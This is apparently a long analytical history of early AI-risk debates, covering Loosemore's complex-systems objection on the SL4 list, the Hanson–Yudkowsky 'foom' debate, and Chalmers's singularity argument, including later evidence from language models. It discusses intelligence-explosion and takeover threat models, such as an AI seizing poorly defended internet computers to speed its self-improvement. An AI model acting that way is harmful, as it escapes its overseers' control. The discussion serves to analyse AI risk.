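Yudkowsky replied that Bayesian decision theory can describe much more of intelligence than naive students think. He bet that he could explain how AIXI, with infinite computing power, would handle any three subtleties of real intelligence that Loosemore named. AIXI is a theoretical agent that considers every computable explanation of its experience, gives simpler ones more weight, and chooses the action with the best expected result. Loosemore answered that Ptolemy's followers could have made the same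 bet, with infinite epicycles in place of infinite computing power.

He was right that this is not a design. The number of possible programs doubles with each added bit of length, so a real computer would face the same explosion of combinations as Yudkowsky's search through all possible mind designs.

In a reply that Loosemore quoted the next day, Yudkowsky said the analogy missed the point. Ellipses are better than epicycles, he argued, because they are simpler. If ellipses were too expensive to compute, astronomers would have to approximate them with epicycles, but they would do this better if they knew the planets moved in ellipses. He thought Bayesian reasoning corresponded to the ellipse and practical AI programs to the approximations.

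Chess programs show how an ideal can be very useful to a designer and still leave most of the design undone. A perfect player would examine every possible continuation to the end of the game, which no computer can do. Programmers started from this ideal, but had the computer look a limited number of moves ahead and estimate who was winning at that point. The ideal gave them the structure of the program, but it didn't tell them how to make that estimate, and they improved it largely through trial and error.

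Yudkowsky wrote that he used Bayesian theory to measure the power of an intelligence. He didn't claim that this ideal was enough to build one, and compared it to measuring the lift on a wing, which is not the same as knowing how to build an aeroplane but "sure helps". In 1901 the Wright brothers built a wind tunnel, measured the lift on about 200 small wing shapes, and used the results to design their later gliders and aeroplane. Their work fits Loosemore's method, since they tested many designs instead of deriving one. It also fits Yudkowsky's point, because they couldn't have compared the wings without measuring lift, and Loosemore didn't provide the measure that his own proposal needed.

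Yudkowsky also demanded an equation from the study of complex systems that made predictions about cognitive systems. Loosemore refused, saying that his argument was about the whole approach and that nobody could answer it one detail at a time. His refusal was partly fair, since a warning that something can't be derived can be sound without an equation, but it left his readers with only a general pattern to judge.

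The pattern was that complex systems as wholes don't behave the way their parts do. A Bayesian AGI made of Bayesian parts would break it, and Loosemore called such a system a "freak" that nobody should believe in without seeing it. The pattern is weaker evidence than he suggested, because researchers usually call a system complex when its behaviour is hard to derive from its parts, so a collection of complex systems will contain few exceptions. Engineers can derive an ordinary computer's arithmetic from the simple logical rules its circuits follow, but nobody would include computers in the collection.

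Loosemore also challenged his opponents to produce a working system. It had to form new and increasingly abstract concepts in fields far from its original programming, through contact with a rich environment, and without any parts likely to make it complex. This was a reasonable reply to people who said the design was obviously sound. But the absence of such a system in 2005 did not show that nobody could build one, and he had no working AGI of his own.

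### Wilson and Goertzel on predictability

Loosemore also wrote that if working AGIs are complex, nobody can absolutely guarantee that one will be friendly, although there may be other indications that it is. Yudkowsky took nearly the opposite position. He said that his concern was Friendly AI and that he had renounced his old ideas of "blind exploration", so he would have to understand exactly what he was doing before he did it.

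Michael Wilson (2005), in *Is complex emergence necessary for AGI?*, gave the fullest defence of this position, in twelve points. He wanted to predict only that an AGI's goals would stay within certain limits, not its particular thoughts or actions, and agreed that predicting much more than its goals would be impossible. The rest of the system could be arbitrarily complex. To make the goals predictable, he would build the AGI from parts that all reason correctly and restrict how they interact, so that any combination of them would also reason correctly.

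The speed limit in the Game of Life shows that this aim is coherent, because it holds for a complex system and we can be sure of it without predicting the system in detail. Loosemore therefore went too far when he wrote that complexity makes guarantees impossible. The dispute is over whether an AGI's goals are more like that speed limit or the list of all Life's patterns. The speed limit can be derived from the rules in one line, but nobody had a comparable derivation for goals, which depend on what the system learns and how it changes itself.

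Wilson thought strict verification was probably possible for designs with unlimited computing power, and said the critical question was whether a practical design could meet the same requirements. He was working on a demonstration and believed he had found suitable replacements for the usual learning methods, but offered this only as a personal opinion. The need for a predictable AGI gave him a good reason to look for such a design, but it wasn't evidence that one existed.

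He also conceded Loosemore's main point about capability, writing that someone could probably build an AI through emergence, given enough brute force, neuroscience or luck. But he called this "a /really bad idea/" because the result would very likely be hostile to human interests. So the two men could agree that trial and error might produce an AGI but disagree about whether anyone should try it.

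Goertzel, whom Wilson quoted in the same message, defined an unpredictable emergent phenomenon as one that people could in principle predict from the behaviour of its parts, but only with an extremely difficult computation. The glider meets only the first half of this definition, since anyone can predict it by applying the rules for four steps. A pattern with millions of cells also follows the rules exactly, but the quickest way to find out what it will do may be to run it.

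The philosopher David Chalmers drew a related distinction in *Varieties of Emergence*. In strong emergence, facts about the whole can't be deduced from facts about the parts, even in principle, while in weak emergence they are only unexpected. Loosemore's argument about method doesn't need strong emergence, because if predicting a design takes as much computation as running it, the designer still has to run it. But someone who can run a design can also test it, change it and test it again, so weak emergence makes engineering slow but not hopeless. Goertzel could accept this and continue with Novamente, and according to Wilson he had long favoured experiments on how an AGI's goals behave.

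### A hundred designs a week

Loosemore thought AGI was possible. "I believe there are other approaches that will let us do it," he wrote in September 2005, but he wouldn't discuss them until people understood his objection. In October he described one. He wanted software tools that would let someone who wasn't an expert programmer produce 100 different designs for a mind, feed them all the same data and compare how they behaved. Each batch would take a week, and then the researcher would start on another hundred. He also wanted to give small artificial minds different systems of motivation and watch how they treated one another in simple virtual worlds.

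In *Loosemore's Proposal*, a thread of 24 October, Wilson replied that the idea wasn't new. He said researchers had tried thousands of neural networks and hundreds of mixed designs over the previous two decades, some with very similar arguments. He added that if Loosemore was proposing a general set of tools, he would have the same basic problems as Flare. Loosemore asked for one example of anybody systematically varying the mechanisms of complete AGI systems. Wilson offered Eurisko, for which Lenat had tried hundreds of heuristics. Eurisko is a good example of trial and error, but it wasn't a complete AGI, and Wilson pointed out that nobody had built a complete AGI.

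Wilson's best objection was that people can invent and enter only so much detail in a week, so 100 designs would have to be either very simple or very similar. The search would then be either too crude to find a working mind or too slow to cover the possibilities. At 100 designs a week, a researcher would need about 200 years to test every combination of just 20 yes-or-no choices.

A search can succeed without testing every design, so its length depends on the proportion of designs that work. If one in 10,000 works, the researcher should need about two years, and if one in a billion works, about 190,000 years. Loosemore had no estimate of this proportion. If designers can't derive a working mind, as he argued, they have a reason to search, but they also lack much of the guidance that would shorten the search.

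Wilson called the experiments on motivation "ridiculously unsafe" and thought that designing an AGI's goals by trial and error would probably get everyone killed. The small systems Loosemore described were unlikely to do that, but Wilson also doubted that findings from them would apply to a much more capable AI. Loosemore's own theory gives grounds for the same doubt, because if the behaviour of a large system doesn't follow from its parts, it may not follow from the behaviour of a small system either.

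### How the dispute ended

The complex-systems argument ended without agreement, and the final quarrel was about psychology. In September 2005 Loosemore said he would ignore further posts that got the basics wrong, and less than two weeks later Wilson thought the debate was past the point of diminishing returns.

The discussion began in May 2006, when *The Conjunction Fallacy Fallacy* (Loosemore, 2006) questioned the usual account of a well-known experiment. In the experiment, people read about Linda, a bright and outspoken woman who studied philosophy and cared about social justice. They then say whether she is more likely to be a bank teller, or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. Many choose the second answer, although every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller. Psychologists call this the conjunction fallacy. Loosemore suggested that people may take "bank teller"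 to mean a bank teller who is not a feminist, and that their answers may come from powerful mental mechanisms that work well in ordinary life.

On 25 August Yudkowsky replied that experimenters had long since ruled out the alternative reading. They had indeed tested it, for example by adding the words "whether or not she is active in the feminist movement", and more than half of their subjects still made the error. He also showed that Loosemore had unknowingly described the standard explanation, which is that people judge how typical something seems instead of how probable it is. Loosemore had named several psychologists, including Mike Oaksford, who he said disagreed with Yudkowsky's analysis, and had mentioned his own criticisms of another, Phil Johnson-Laird. Yudkowsky looked up both men, found no papers in the field he meant, and called Loosemore "rather ignorant and rather unaware of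 it". That judgment was too quick, because Oaksford is known for arguing that apparent errors in reasoning experiments can be sensible, which is close to Loosemore's point, though Oaksford worked mainly on other tasks.

On the evening of 26 August, Loosemore posted his collected writings to the list in at least nine parts, including the complex-systems essays and his side of the psychology dispute. SL4 banned him around this time. Defenders of the ban later said he had been dishonest and had falsely claimed to be an expert on the conjunction fallacy. Loosemore said Yudkowsky's circle suppressed dissent.

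The archive partly supports both accounts. For about a year, Loosemore was able to post his objection and list members answered it at length and in detail, so he wasn't silenced for making it. Other critics also got proper replies. In June 2006, for example, Yudkowsky patiently explained to the computer scientist Bill Hibbard why he had singled out Hibbard's work for criticism in a draft chapter. But Yudkowsky was both the list's founder and Loosemore's main opponent, and the discussion increasingly turned to whether Loosemore was qualified to take part. Loosemore did something similar when he refused to describe his alternative to anyone who hadn't accepted his premise. His knowledge of the Linda experiment had no bearing on whether a designer can derive a mind from its parts, and when he left, the list lost the person who had raised that question most persistently.

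In a comment on GreaterWrong, Loosemore cited two published versions of his argument, one in the proceedings of a 2006 AGI workshop, which Goertzel co-edited, and the other in a 2011 book on nanotechnology and the brain.

### Trained language models

The later development of large language models fits Loosemore's view that people would have to build a complete system and let it learn before they knew what they had. Developers connect many simple units, without deriving the design from a theory of mind, and train the network to predict the next word or piece of a word in enormous amounts of text. After each batch of predictions, an algorithm slightly adjusts the strengths of the connections to reduce the errors. The models develop abilities such as translation and programming without anyone writing rules for them, and developers find out what a model can do by testing it.

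It also fits Chalmers's description of emergence. In an early message on the subject, Chalmers contrasted conventional programs, which behave in complicated ways because programmers arrange them in complicated ways, with neural networks and the Game of Life, where simple mechanisms combined in simple ways produce interesting results.

Language models meet part of Loosemore's 2005 challenge, since they form concepts that no programmer defined. But they don't refute him, because he asked for a system without complex parts, and he would have called a network of adapting units complex.

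Yudkowsky's comparison with lift has also held up quite well. The usual training score comes from probability theory. A model loses one bit if it gave the correct next word a probability of one half, and two bits if it gave it one quarter. The score measures success without specifying the mechanism, which training produces.

The search was very different from the one Loosemore proposed. Developers tried many variations, but much of the improvement came from using more data and computing power with the same basic network design, the transformer, which researchers at Google introduced in 2017. They didn't have to compare hundreds of different cognitive systems every week. Training is also a search, through settings of the network, but the algorithm calculates which way to adjust every connection instead of trying settings at random. This avoids the limit that Wilson identified, because no person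 has to invent each candidate.

Loosemore had also doubted that researchers could start with a system that works in narrow circumstances and extend it to general ones. Language models count against the strong form of this claim. Their developers started with small models that could do little more than continue a sentence, and extended them to a wide range of tasks without first solving the problem of complexity.

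Developers can predict a model's average prediction score, which improves smoothly with scale, more reliably than its particular abilities. OpenAI reported in 2023 that it had forecast GPT-4's final score from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computing power. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined existing data on whether the results of small models predict those of larger ones on specific tasks. They found predictable trends in only 39 per cent of cases, and apparently harmless changes to an experiment could alter the trend completely.

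Some of the surprises come from how people score the tasks. If a model must get all ten steps of a task right, raising its success rate on each step from 80 to 90 to 95 per cent raises its overall success rate from 11 to 35 to 60 per cent. Steady improvement on each step then looks like a jump in the overall score. This doesn't explain every case, but where it does, a better measurement can make the ability easier to forecast.

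The smooth trends are regularities in the whole that researchers found by experiment before anyone could fully explain them. Loosemore was right to expect such regularities, but he underestimated how useful they could be. A developer who can't derive a trend can still measure it on small models and use it to plan a larger one.

Developers of language models still depend on testing for safety, and as of October 2026 no general-purpose AI system came with a proof that its goals would stay within set limits. This agrees with Loosemore's prediction that builders would have to look for indications of friendliness instead of guarantees. It doesn't answer Wilson, who accepted that people could build an AI this way but objected that its goals would be unreliable.

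## The Hanson–Yudkowsky debate, 2008

In 2008 Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky both wrote for the blog Overcoming Bias, where they resumed an argument they had begun on the Extropians list ten years earlier. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects their posts, guest posts by Carl Shulman and James Miller, and a transcript of a live debate from 2011. "Foom" is slang for a hard takeoff.

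Yudkowsky expected the takeoff to be fast, taking weeks or hours instead of years or decades. He also expected it to be local, meaning that one AI would end up far more capable than anything else in the world. Hanson objected mainly to the claim that it would be local, while most other critics objected to the predicted speed.

Hanson also expected rapid change. In June 2008 he counted perhaps four past jumps in the speed of growth, which came with animal brains, humans, farming and industry. From their timing and size, he estimated that another jump would be substantially overdue in a century, and that after it the economy would double every week to month, compared with about every 15 years now. An economy that doubles every month grows about 4,000-fold in a year, but Hanson expected the growth to be spread widely, as it was in the industrial revolution.

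To see what a local takeoff requires, suppose a project starts with a hundred-thousandth of the world's productive capacity, and the rest of the world doubles its capacity every month. If the project doubles every day, it overtakes everyone else combined in about 17 days. If it doubles every 15 days, it needs about 16 months. If rivals can copy its improvements within a few weeks, it may never get far ahead.

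### Engelbart's team

Hanson began in November by imagining a company called UberTool, which has found a set of tools that are good for improving one another. It plans to keep the improved versions to itself until it can enter and dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would persuade an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of working. Tools often help to improve other tools, he wrote, but these bursts of mutual improvement usually end quickly. He thought that no more than three in human history had substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy.

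Hanson thought Douglas Engelbart, an American computer pioneer, had come closest to trying it. In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to build a rapidly improving set of tools for thinking, and he then led a skilled team that worked on them for years. In 1968 he showed about a thousand computer professionals a mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. He never suggested that his team would take over the world, but it had a long head start with the century's most powerful invention. The team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed. As far as Hanson could tell, its tools hadn't made it radically productive, even at improving the tools.

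Hanson doubted that travelling forward in time to see a demonstration of modern software would have helped Engelbart much. He argued that most tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few key ones, and that the small ones usually come from a large community of builders and users.

Yudkowsky replied that a computer might make its users 10 per cent better at some tasks, but people still did most of the work. A computer mouse doesn't design better mice on its own. In his 1998 model's terms, k was below 1. If a 10 per cent gain produces a further gain a tenth as large, and so on, the total is only about 11 per cent. Rivals could also copy much of what the team learned.

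This explains Engelbart's case well. It also means the case can't show what happens when tools do most of the improving themselves, only that a loop of tools improving tools can stall when people do most of it. The case is still evidence against predicting a takeoff merely because such a loop exists.

### Why discoveries might spread

According to Hanson, one competitor can pull far ahead when success depends on a few crucial design choices, when each win makes the next one easier, and when rivals can't find out how the leader did it. Early life, for example, seems to have eliminated every other form of life on Earth. Farmers and industrialists gained smaller leads over their neighbours, mainly because knowledge had become easier to copy.

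Yudkowsky's favourite precedent was the human brain, which gave humans abilities far beyond those of chimpanzees. Hanson answered that chimpanzees couldn't acquire the improvement because useful genes rarely cross between species. Ideas do spread between human groups, so he asked why an AI's discoveries wouldn't soon reach other AIs too.

Hanson had asked why rival AIs would fall behind. Yudkowsky thought the answer was obvious, since a person can't install a better algorithm in their cortex. That explains why people would fall behind, but a rival AI could run the better algorithm if it got hold of it. Hanson told Yudkowsky that this was the key point he had been waiting for him to argue.

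Yudkowsky's claim that the takeoff would be local depends largely on his claim that it would be fast. A company that takes five years to improve its AI will lose staff to competitors, publish some of its methods and sell products that others can study, while one that needs only five days might keep everything secret until secrecy no longer matters.

### Content and architecture

Hanson also thought that an AI's ability depends more on its content (what it knows) than on its architecture. He defended Cyc, Lenat's database of common-sense knowledge, and the lesson Lenat had drawn from Eurisko, that AI programs learn slowly because they know so little. If this is right, a small team with a brilliant design would still have to collect a vast amount of knowledge or buy it from others, so it couldn't outgrow the rest of the world on its own.

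Yudkowsky thought that knowledge without the right algorithms was "only a tape recorder playing back human words". He wrote that he would not fear Cyc even if it ran on a computer the size of the Moon. He argued that people overlook the brain's algorithms because introspection doesn't reveal them, so they give the credit to the knowledge they can see.

Both men had some evidence on their side. A chimpanzee raised in a library doesn't become a scholar, and a clever person raised without language or teachers doesn't invent physics. The comparison with chimpanzees shows that architecture can make an enormous difference, but not that an AI with a better architecture than ours could do without centuries of accumulated knowledge, or acquire it in a week.

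### Which abstractions to trust

A disagreement about method underlay these disputes. Hanson argued that people understand new things through abstractions, which keep some details and ignore others. For example, a hammer's weight and volume matter to someone packing it, but in a thunderstorm what matters is that it conducts electricity. He wanted to use abstractions from the economics of growth and innovation because thousands of researchers had tested them over decades. He thought people should test new theories like Yudkowsky's on familiar cases before applying them to unfamiliar ones.

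Yudkowsky replied with the example of Socrates drinking hemlock. Someone can predict that the hemlock will kill Socrates because it has killed other people. A chemist who has never seen a poisoning can also predict it by knowing how hemlock affects the junctions between nerves and muscles. The second method works even when there are no similar cases.

*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013), a technical report on the questions the debate had left open, added an argument from economics, the Lucas critique. Economists had observed that unemployment tended to fall when inflation rose. When the US central bank tried to exploit this in the 1970s, employers and workers changed their expectations, and the relationship broke down. Similarly, people with essentially unchanging brains produced every growth curve in recorded history, so those curves may not hold once brains start to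 improve.

The Lucas critique is a good reason to distrust Hanson's forecast of a doubling time of a week to a month, but it doesn't show what will replace the old curve. The chemist can predict an unprecedented death because chemists have tested their theory on many other molecules, but Yudkowsky had no comparably tested theory of intelligence. He had also underestimated the rival theory, writing that economists treated discoveries as the product of a black box. He withdrew the remark when Hanson and a reader pointed him to a literature on where innovations come from.

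### Evolution, brains and culture

Yudkowsky's own abstraction was the optimization process, something that can hit a small target in a large space of possibilities. Shuffling the parts of a car at random will almost certainly not produce a vehicle. An engineer can find one of the rare arrangements that work, and natural selection can also find rare working designs, though much more slowly.

Evolution spreads a useful mutation slowly, and the time it takes depends on the size of the population. By Yudkowsky's calculation, a mutation that gives its carriers a 3 per cent advantage takes about 768 generations to spread through a population of 100,000. A programmer, by contrast, can design a system with a hundred interdependent parts in an afternoon. Most animal brains had little lasting effect because what an animal learned died with it, and because each species had a narrow range of skills.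 A beaver, for example, can build a dam but can't work out how to build a beehive. With language and writing, people could learn almost anything and add to what earlier generations knew.

Yudkowsky argued that each of these optimizers had mostly changed other things rather than itself. Evolution produced cats and butterflies, but only occasionally something that improved evolution, such as sexual reproduction. People invented science, but the brains doing the science stayed the same. He called this unchanged part "protected". A self-improving AI would have no protected part, because it could redesign its own methods of thinking.

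For example, suppose an AI's programmers ask it to write a better algorithm for storing and retrieving memories. If the AI itself uses the old algorithm, it can switch to the new one and may do better at the next task. Yudkowsky compared this to reinvesting interest. An investor who spends the interest on $100 at 10 per cent a year receives $500 over 50 years, while one who reinvests it gains about $11,600.

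Yudkowsky didn't think every self-improvement loop would be enough for an intelligence explosion. He imagined an optimizing compiler that runs out of time before it finds every possible speed-up, so a faster copy of it can find a few more. If the first round makes it 20 per cent faster, the next two bring the total to 24 and then 24.8 per cent, and the total never exceeds 25 per cent. Eurisko's self-improvement loop was more complete, but it also ran out of improvements.

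Yudkowsky thought Eurisko lacked insight, which he defined as knowledge, such as calculus, that makes a whole range of problems easier to solve. He expected a sudden change when an AI understood the theory of AI well enough to rewrite both its own code and a standard AI textbook. Hanson agreed that such insights exist but thought that a few were broad and many were narrow. If so, an AI that could rewrite the textbook would still have many small problems to solve.

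### The uranium pile

Yudkowsky's model for a sudden change was the first controlled nuclear chain reaction, which Enrico Fermi's team started in a pile of uranium and graphite under a Chicago stadium on 2 December 1942. When a neutron split a uranium atom, the atom released more neutrons, some of which split other atoms. The reaction depended on k, the average number of new neutrons each neutron led to. As the team slowly pulled out a rod that absorbed neutrons, the neutron level rose and then settled at a new value. After they pulled the rod out another twelve inches, the level kept rising.

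At that point k was 1.0006. The reaction doubled every two minutes until Fermi's team shut it down after 28 minutes, long enough for 14 doublings, or a 16,000-fold increase. The last adjustment was small, but it turned a reaction that would have levelled off into one that kept growing.

The pile also shows why k alone can't predict how fast a takeoff would be. About 0.6 per cent of the neutrons came out late, from the breakdown of fragments of split atoms. For the prompt neutrons alone, which came out immediately, k was 0.9946, so the reaction could grow only as fast as the late ones arrived. If k had been 1.0006 for the prompt neutrons alone, the reaction would have doubled every tenth of a second. Each doubling would still have taken about 1,155 generations, but each generation would have been about 1/1,200 as long.

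An AI's quick rewrite of its own code resembles a prompt neutron, and an improvement that needs a new chip factory resembles a delayed one. Yudkowsky's argument therefore required k to exceed 1 from the quick improvements alone. He suggested several ways an AI might reach this level, such as taking over poorly defended computers on the internet or renting many computers. He thought 10,000 times the computing power might be enough to start the reaction, even if it made the AI improve itself only ten times as fast.

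Yudkowsky wrote in 2013 that he didn't intend Fermi's nuclear pile as an argument by analogy. Fermi could stop the reaction in time because he understood uranium and had calculated in advance when the pile would go critical. Nobody could make such a calculation for an AI, which is a reason for caution whether or not a takeoff is likely.

### The keyhole

In two posts of December 2008, "Recursive Self-Improvement" and "Hard Takeoff", Yudkowsky argued that a self-improving AI would almost certainly either stall or take off. He wrote in "Recursive Self-Improvement" that steady, moderate growth would need "exactly the right law of diminishing returns" to fit through an "extremely narrow" keyhole. As evidence, he observed that evolution had kept improving the brain under roughly constant pressure without slowing down, and that people with roughly constant brains had produced exponential growth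 in technology. He thought that if each improvement also sped up the next, growth at a human pace would be a remarkable coincidence.

In "Hard Takeoff," Yudkowsky wrote that no mathematics could predict the course of a takeoff because there would be too many sudden jumps and obstacles. A reader objected that if he couldn't predict the curve, he couldn't rule out one that takes six months. He replied that these are different problems, since an astronomer who can't predict an asteroid's exact path can still calculate that the region it must pass through to hit Earth is small.

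The answer is logically sound, but it works only if the target is small compared with the range of possible paths. Astronomers know that range from the laws of motion and measurements of the asteroid, but AI forecasters have to assume it. If a forecaster gives equal weight to each tenfold range of doubling times from a day to a thousand years, a doubling time between a month and 20 years has a 43 per cent chance. If the range starts at one second, the chance is still 23 per cent. Another reader made a similar point about Yudkowsky's equation for compound interest, which allows any growth rate and has no special value that separates slow from fast.

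Yudkowsky could reply that the doubling time wouldn't stay constant, since a better AI improves itself faster. Suppose an AI's ability y grows at a rate proportional to yᵖ, and the first doubling takes two years. Each later doubling also takes two years if p is 1, longer than the one before if p is below 1, because returns diminish, and less time than the one before if p is above 1.

| p | Tenth doubling | Time to grow about a thousandfold |
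|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 3.7 years | 28 years |
| 1 | 2 years | 20 years |
| 1.1 | 13 months | 15 years |
| 1.5 | 32 days | 6.6 years |
| 2 | 1.4 days | 4 years |

The start is slow for every value of p in the table, and people would have at least four years to watch the AI grow a thousandfold. But the last two rows support part of Yudkowsky's argument, because growth eventually becomes very fast if the same law continues to hold. The first doubling time matters as much as p. If it were two days instead of two years, even steady doubling would produce a thousandfold increase in 20 days.

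So the keyhole argument doesn't rule out years of visible, moderate growth before a takeoff, and during those years the rival projects in Hanson's argument would have time to copy the leader.

The evidence from evolution is also weaker than it looks. Yudkowsky argued that evolution did not take ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. But nobody has measured how much intelligence each step added. Selection for intelligence may also have become stronger over time, which would hide diminishing returns. And only a species that became intelligent can ask the question, so we would see such a history even if most lineages got stuck. Yudkowsky discussed all three problems in 2013 and still thought that the fossils counted against steeply rising difficulty. That is plausible up to the human level, but fossils provide no evidence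 about difficulty beyond it.

### Returns on cognitive reinvestment

*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* put the dispute in terms that Hanson, an economist, could use. The question was how much additional mental work an AI gets back when it invests its mental work in faster hardware, larger programs or better algorithms. Yudkowsky called this the return on cognitive reinvestment and described three possibilities.

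In an "intelligence fizzle", k is below 1 because each further gain of the same size takes a multiple of the effort the last one took. Suppose the gain equals the base-10 logarithm of the work invested. A thousand units of work then produce a gain of 3, and reinvesting that gain, for a total of 1,003 units, raises it only to about 3.001. In an "intelligence combustion", k is slightly above 1, and AIs gradually speed up an economy in which no single AI matters much. Yudkowsky attributed roughly this view to Hanson, who hadn't confirmed that the description was fair. An "intelligence explosion" needs a k well above 1 and quick reinvestment.

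He then listed historical evidence and found that it didn't follow one law. The computing power a fixed chess program needs grows exponentially with the number of moves it looks ahead, which suggests that self-improvement would fizzle out. But better software had produced large gains on less hardware. By his figures, the 1997 machine Deep Blue was rated about 2,700, and a later program, Deep Rybka 3, reached 3,202 with about a fifth of the computing power. That rating gap implies an expected score of about 95 per cent against Deep Blue. Science was a less encouraging example, because the number of papers had grown exponentially but he doubted that the world had changed more from 1970 to 2010 than from 1930 to 1970.

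The chess programs are good evidence that algorithms can matter more than hardware. But human programmers made the improvements over about a decade, so the example doesn't measure how much a program could improve itself.

Yudkowsky proposed that researchers turn each side's assumptions into explicit growth curves, discard those that conflict with history, and see what the remaining ones predict. He expected this to favour a takeoff but hadn't done it. He also listed important questions that he couldn't answer:

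- How quickly would an AI be improving when it reached roughly human level?
- Would its early growth be smooth or jerky?
- How much are better researchers worth to an AI project, compared with a thousand times the computing power?
- When would AGI arrive? He and Shulman had median estimates 45 years apart.

Yudkowsky had also become less definite about speed. In 2008 he used "fast" to mean weeks or hours. In 2013 he wrote that an AI might spend "months or years" or "days or seconds" improving itself before it became superintelligent. He was also somewhat uncertain whether a takeoff would naturally be local. These are large concessions, because Hanson objected mainly to the idea of a local takeoff, and a period of years would give other projects a chance to keep up.

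Still, Yudkowsky reasonably complained that Hanson's model, which was built on software copies of human brains, allowed for more minds but left out larger, faster and better-designed ones. Hanson replied that leaving something out of a model didn't mean he thought it was negligible. That is true of models in general, but if the omitted factors all speed up growth, the forecast will be too slow.

### What they said later

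Hanson and Yudkowsky debated in person in June 2011 at Jane Street Capital, a trading firm in New York. They argued over whether the first to have an intelligence explosion would quickly dominate a much larger share of the world than the first farmers or industrialists had. The audience favoured Yudkowsky by 45 votes to 40 before the debate and Hanson by 33 to 32 afterwards. Hanson wrote that this probably meant little, since contrarians usually win such debates.

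In October 2017 Yudkowsky claimed that AlphaGo Zero, a Go program from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, had strengthened his side of the debate. The program learned by playing against itself, without records of human games, and after three days it was better than the version that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol the year before. Yudkowsky pointed out that it had improved by discarding centuries of human knowledge of Go, and that its architecture was simpler than its predecessors'. He wrote that he would have lost money betting against such rapid progress, because the outcome was more extreme than his own position on the question that divided him from Hanson.

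Hanson replied that computer scientists had long had simple, general tools that beat people at particular tasks, such as sorting a list, but that many such tools together had not produced anything close to general intelligence. He was right that Go is a narrow test. It has fixed rules and a clear winner, so a program can very easily create its own experience, which it can't do in medicine or politics. But AlphaGo Zero shows that a program can sometimes do without accumulated human content, even in a field where experts have spent their lives acquiring it.

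In 2023 Hanson still considered a sudden local takeoff very unlikely. He thought it would require an AI to find a way of improving itself that was far better than earlier methods and worked for a wide range of tasks, without its owners noticing.

Yudkowsky's warnings later became stronger, and his description of how people build AI changed. In the 2008 debate, he had pictured an AI that understood its own source code and design. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, published in September 2025, he and Nate Soares wrote that developers grow modern AIs instead of crafting them, because they design the training process but don't understand the billions of numbers it produces. He and Soares still expected AIs to become able to build more intelligent successors.

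### What deep learning has tested

Deep learning, the training of large neural networks, partly supports both Hanson and Yudkowsky in their argument about content and architecture. Language models needed enormous amounts of human writing, as Hanson's emphasis on content would suggest. But nobody had to enter the knowledge by hand, as Lenat's staff did for Cyc, and one general design worked for many tasks, whereas Hanson had expected AI to depend more on specialised parts from many suppliers.

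Hanson's argument about leaks has held up so far. Google researchers published the transformer, and OpenAI used it to build the GPT models that made language models famous. As of October 2026, several companies were competing at the frontier, and none had outgrown the rest of the industry, let alone the world economy.

Yudkowsky's expectations about hardware have proved less accurate. In 2008 he suspected that much of the brain's parallel processing only compensated for its slow neurons, and that a well-designed AI could think much faster than a person on a medium-sized cluster of computers. The successful systems needed vast numbers of chips working in parallel, though he could still be right about what a better design would need. OpenAI researchers reported in 2020 that ten times the computing power reduced a language model's prediction error by only about 11 per cent. That resembles the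 fizzle, but a small reduction in error can make a model much more useful, so the result doesn't settle how large the returns on intelligence are.

The years of gradual progress are weaker evidence against Yudkowsky than they may seem. He expected human programmers to develop an AI until it could greatly improve itself, and he predicted a sudden change only after that. Most progress in deep learning belongs to the earlier period, about which he and Hanson disagreed much less.

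A reader of "Hard Takeoff" anticipated how the later period might differ from Yudkowsky's picture. He suggested that an AI's code would be fairly short and already well optimized, and that its mind would consist mostly of a vast number of learned coefficients, as in a neural network. Rewriting the code would then help only to a limited extent, and the AI might not understand the coefficients any better than people do. He added that the AI could still build a better successor.

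If each successor takes three months to develop and train, four generations fit into a year. Ability roughly doubles over the year if each generation is 20 per cent better than the last, and grows 16-fold if each is twice as good. In both cases, competitors have three months to catch up before the next generation arrives.

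## Chalmers's premise and the philosophical case against it

In 2010 the philosopher David Chalmers rewrote Good's argument so that anyone who rejected it would have to say which premise was false. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, defined three terms. "AI" is a system at least as intelligent as an average human. "AI+" is more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" is at least as far beyond that person as that person is beyond a mouse. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

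1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.
4. Therefore, there will be AI++ before too long.

Chalmers used "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades. He thought there was a better than even chance of human-level AI before 2100, but said he would be surprised to see it within three decades. He thought the main obstacle was finding the right algorithms, so he distrusted dates based on hardware trends.

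He attached the condition "absent defeaters" to every line. A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war, a ban, or an AI that doesn't want a successor. Chalmers rejected a broader definition that would count anything that prevents a singularity, because it would make the conclusion almost trivial. But he did count shortages of resources. If an AI could design a better chip but couldn't get a factory to make it, that would be a defeater, and the argument would still be sound. His conclusion therefore doesn't include the claim in step 4 of the five-step argument that such shortages won't stop the loop.

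Chalmers supported premise 1 with two arguments. The first is that the brain is a machine, so people should eventually be able to simulate one closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. The second is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so designers with foresight should be able to produce it much faster. He later gave the argument from evolution a secondary role, partly because intelligence may have evolved only through extraordinary luck, and any species able to consider the question must have had that luck.

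Premise 2 depends on what Chalmers called an extendible method, one that people can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. Biological reproduction isn't extendible, because people can't easily improve it to get more intelligent children. Brain simulation isn't either, because making a simulation more accurate doesn't make it more intelligent. But programmers can usually improve a program or a learning algorithm, and premise 2 requires only a small improvement.

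### The proportionality thesis

Chalmers's step from AI+ to AI++ depends on the proportionality thesis, which holds that a rise in intelligence always brings at least a proportionate rise in the ability to design intelligent systems. He called it the most crucial assumption in this part of the argument.

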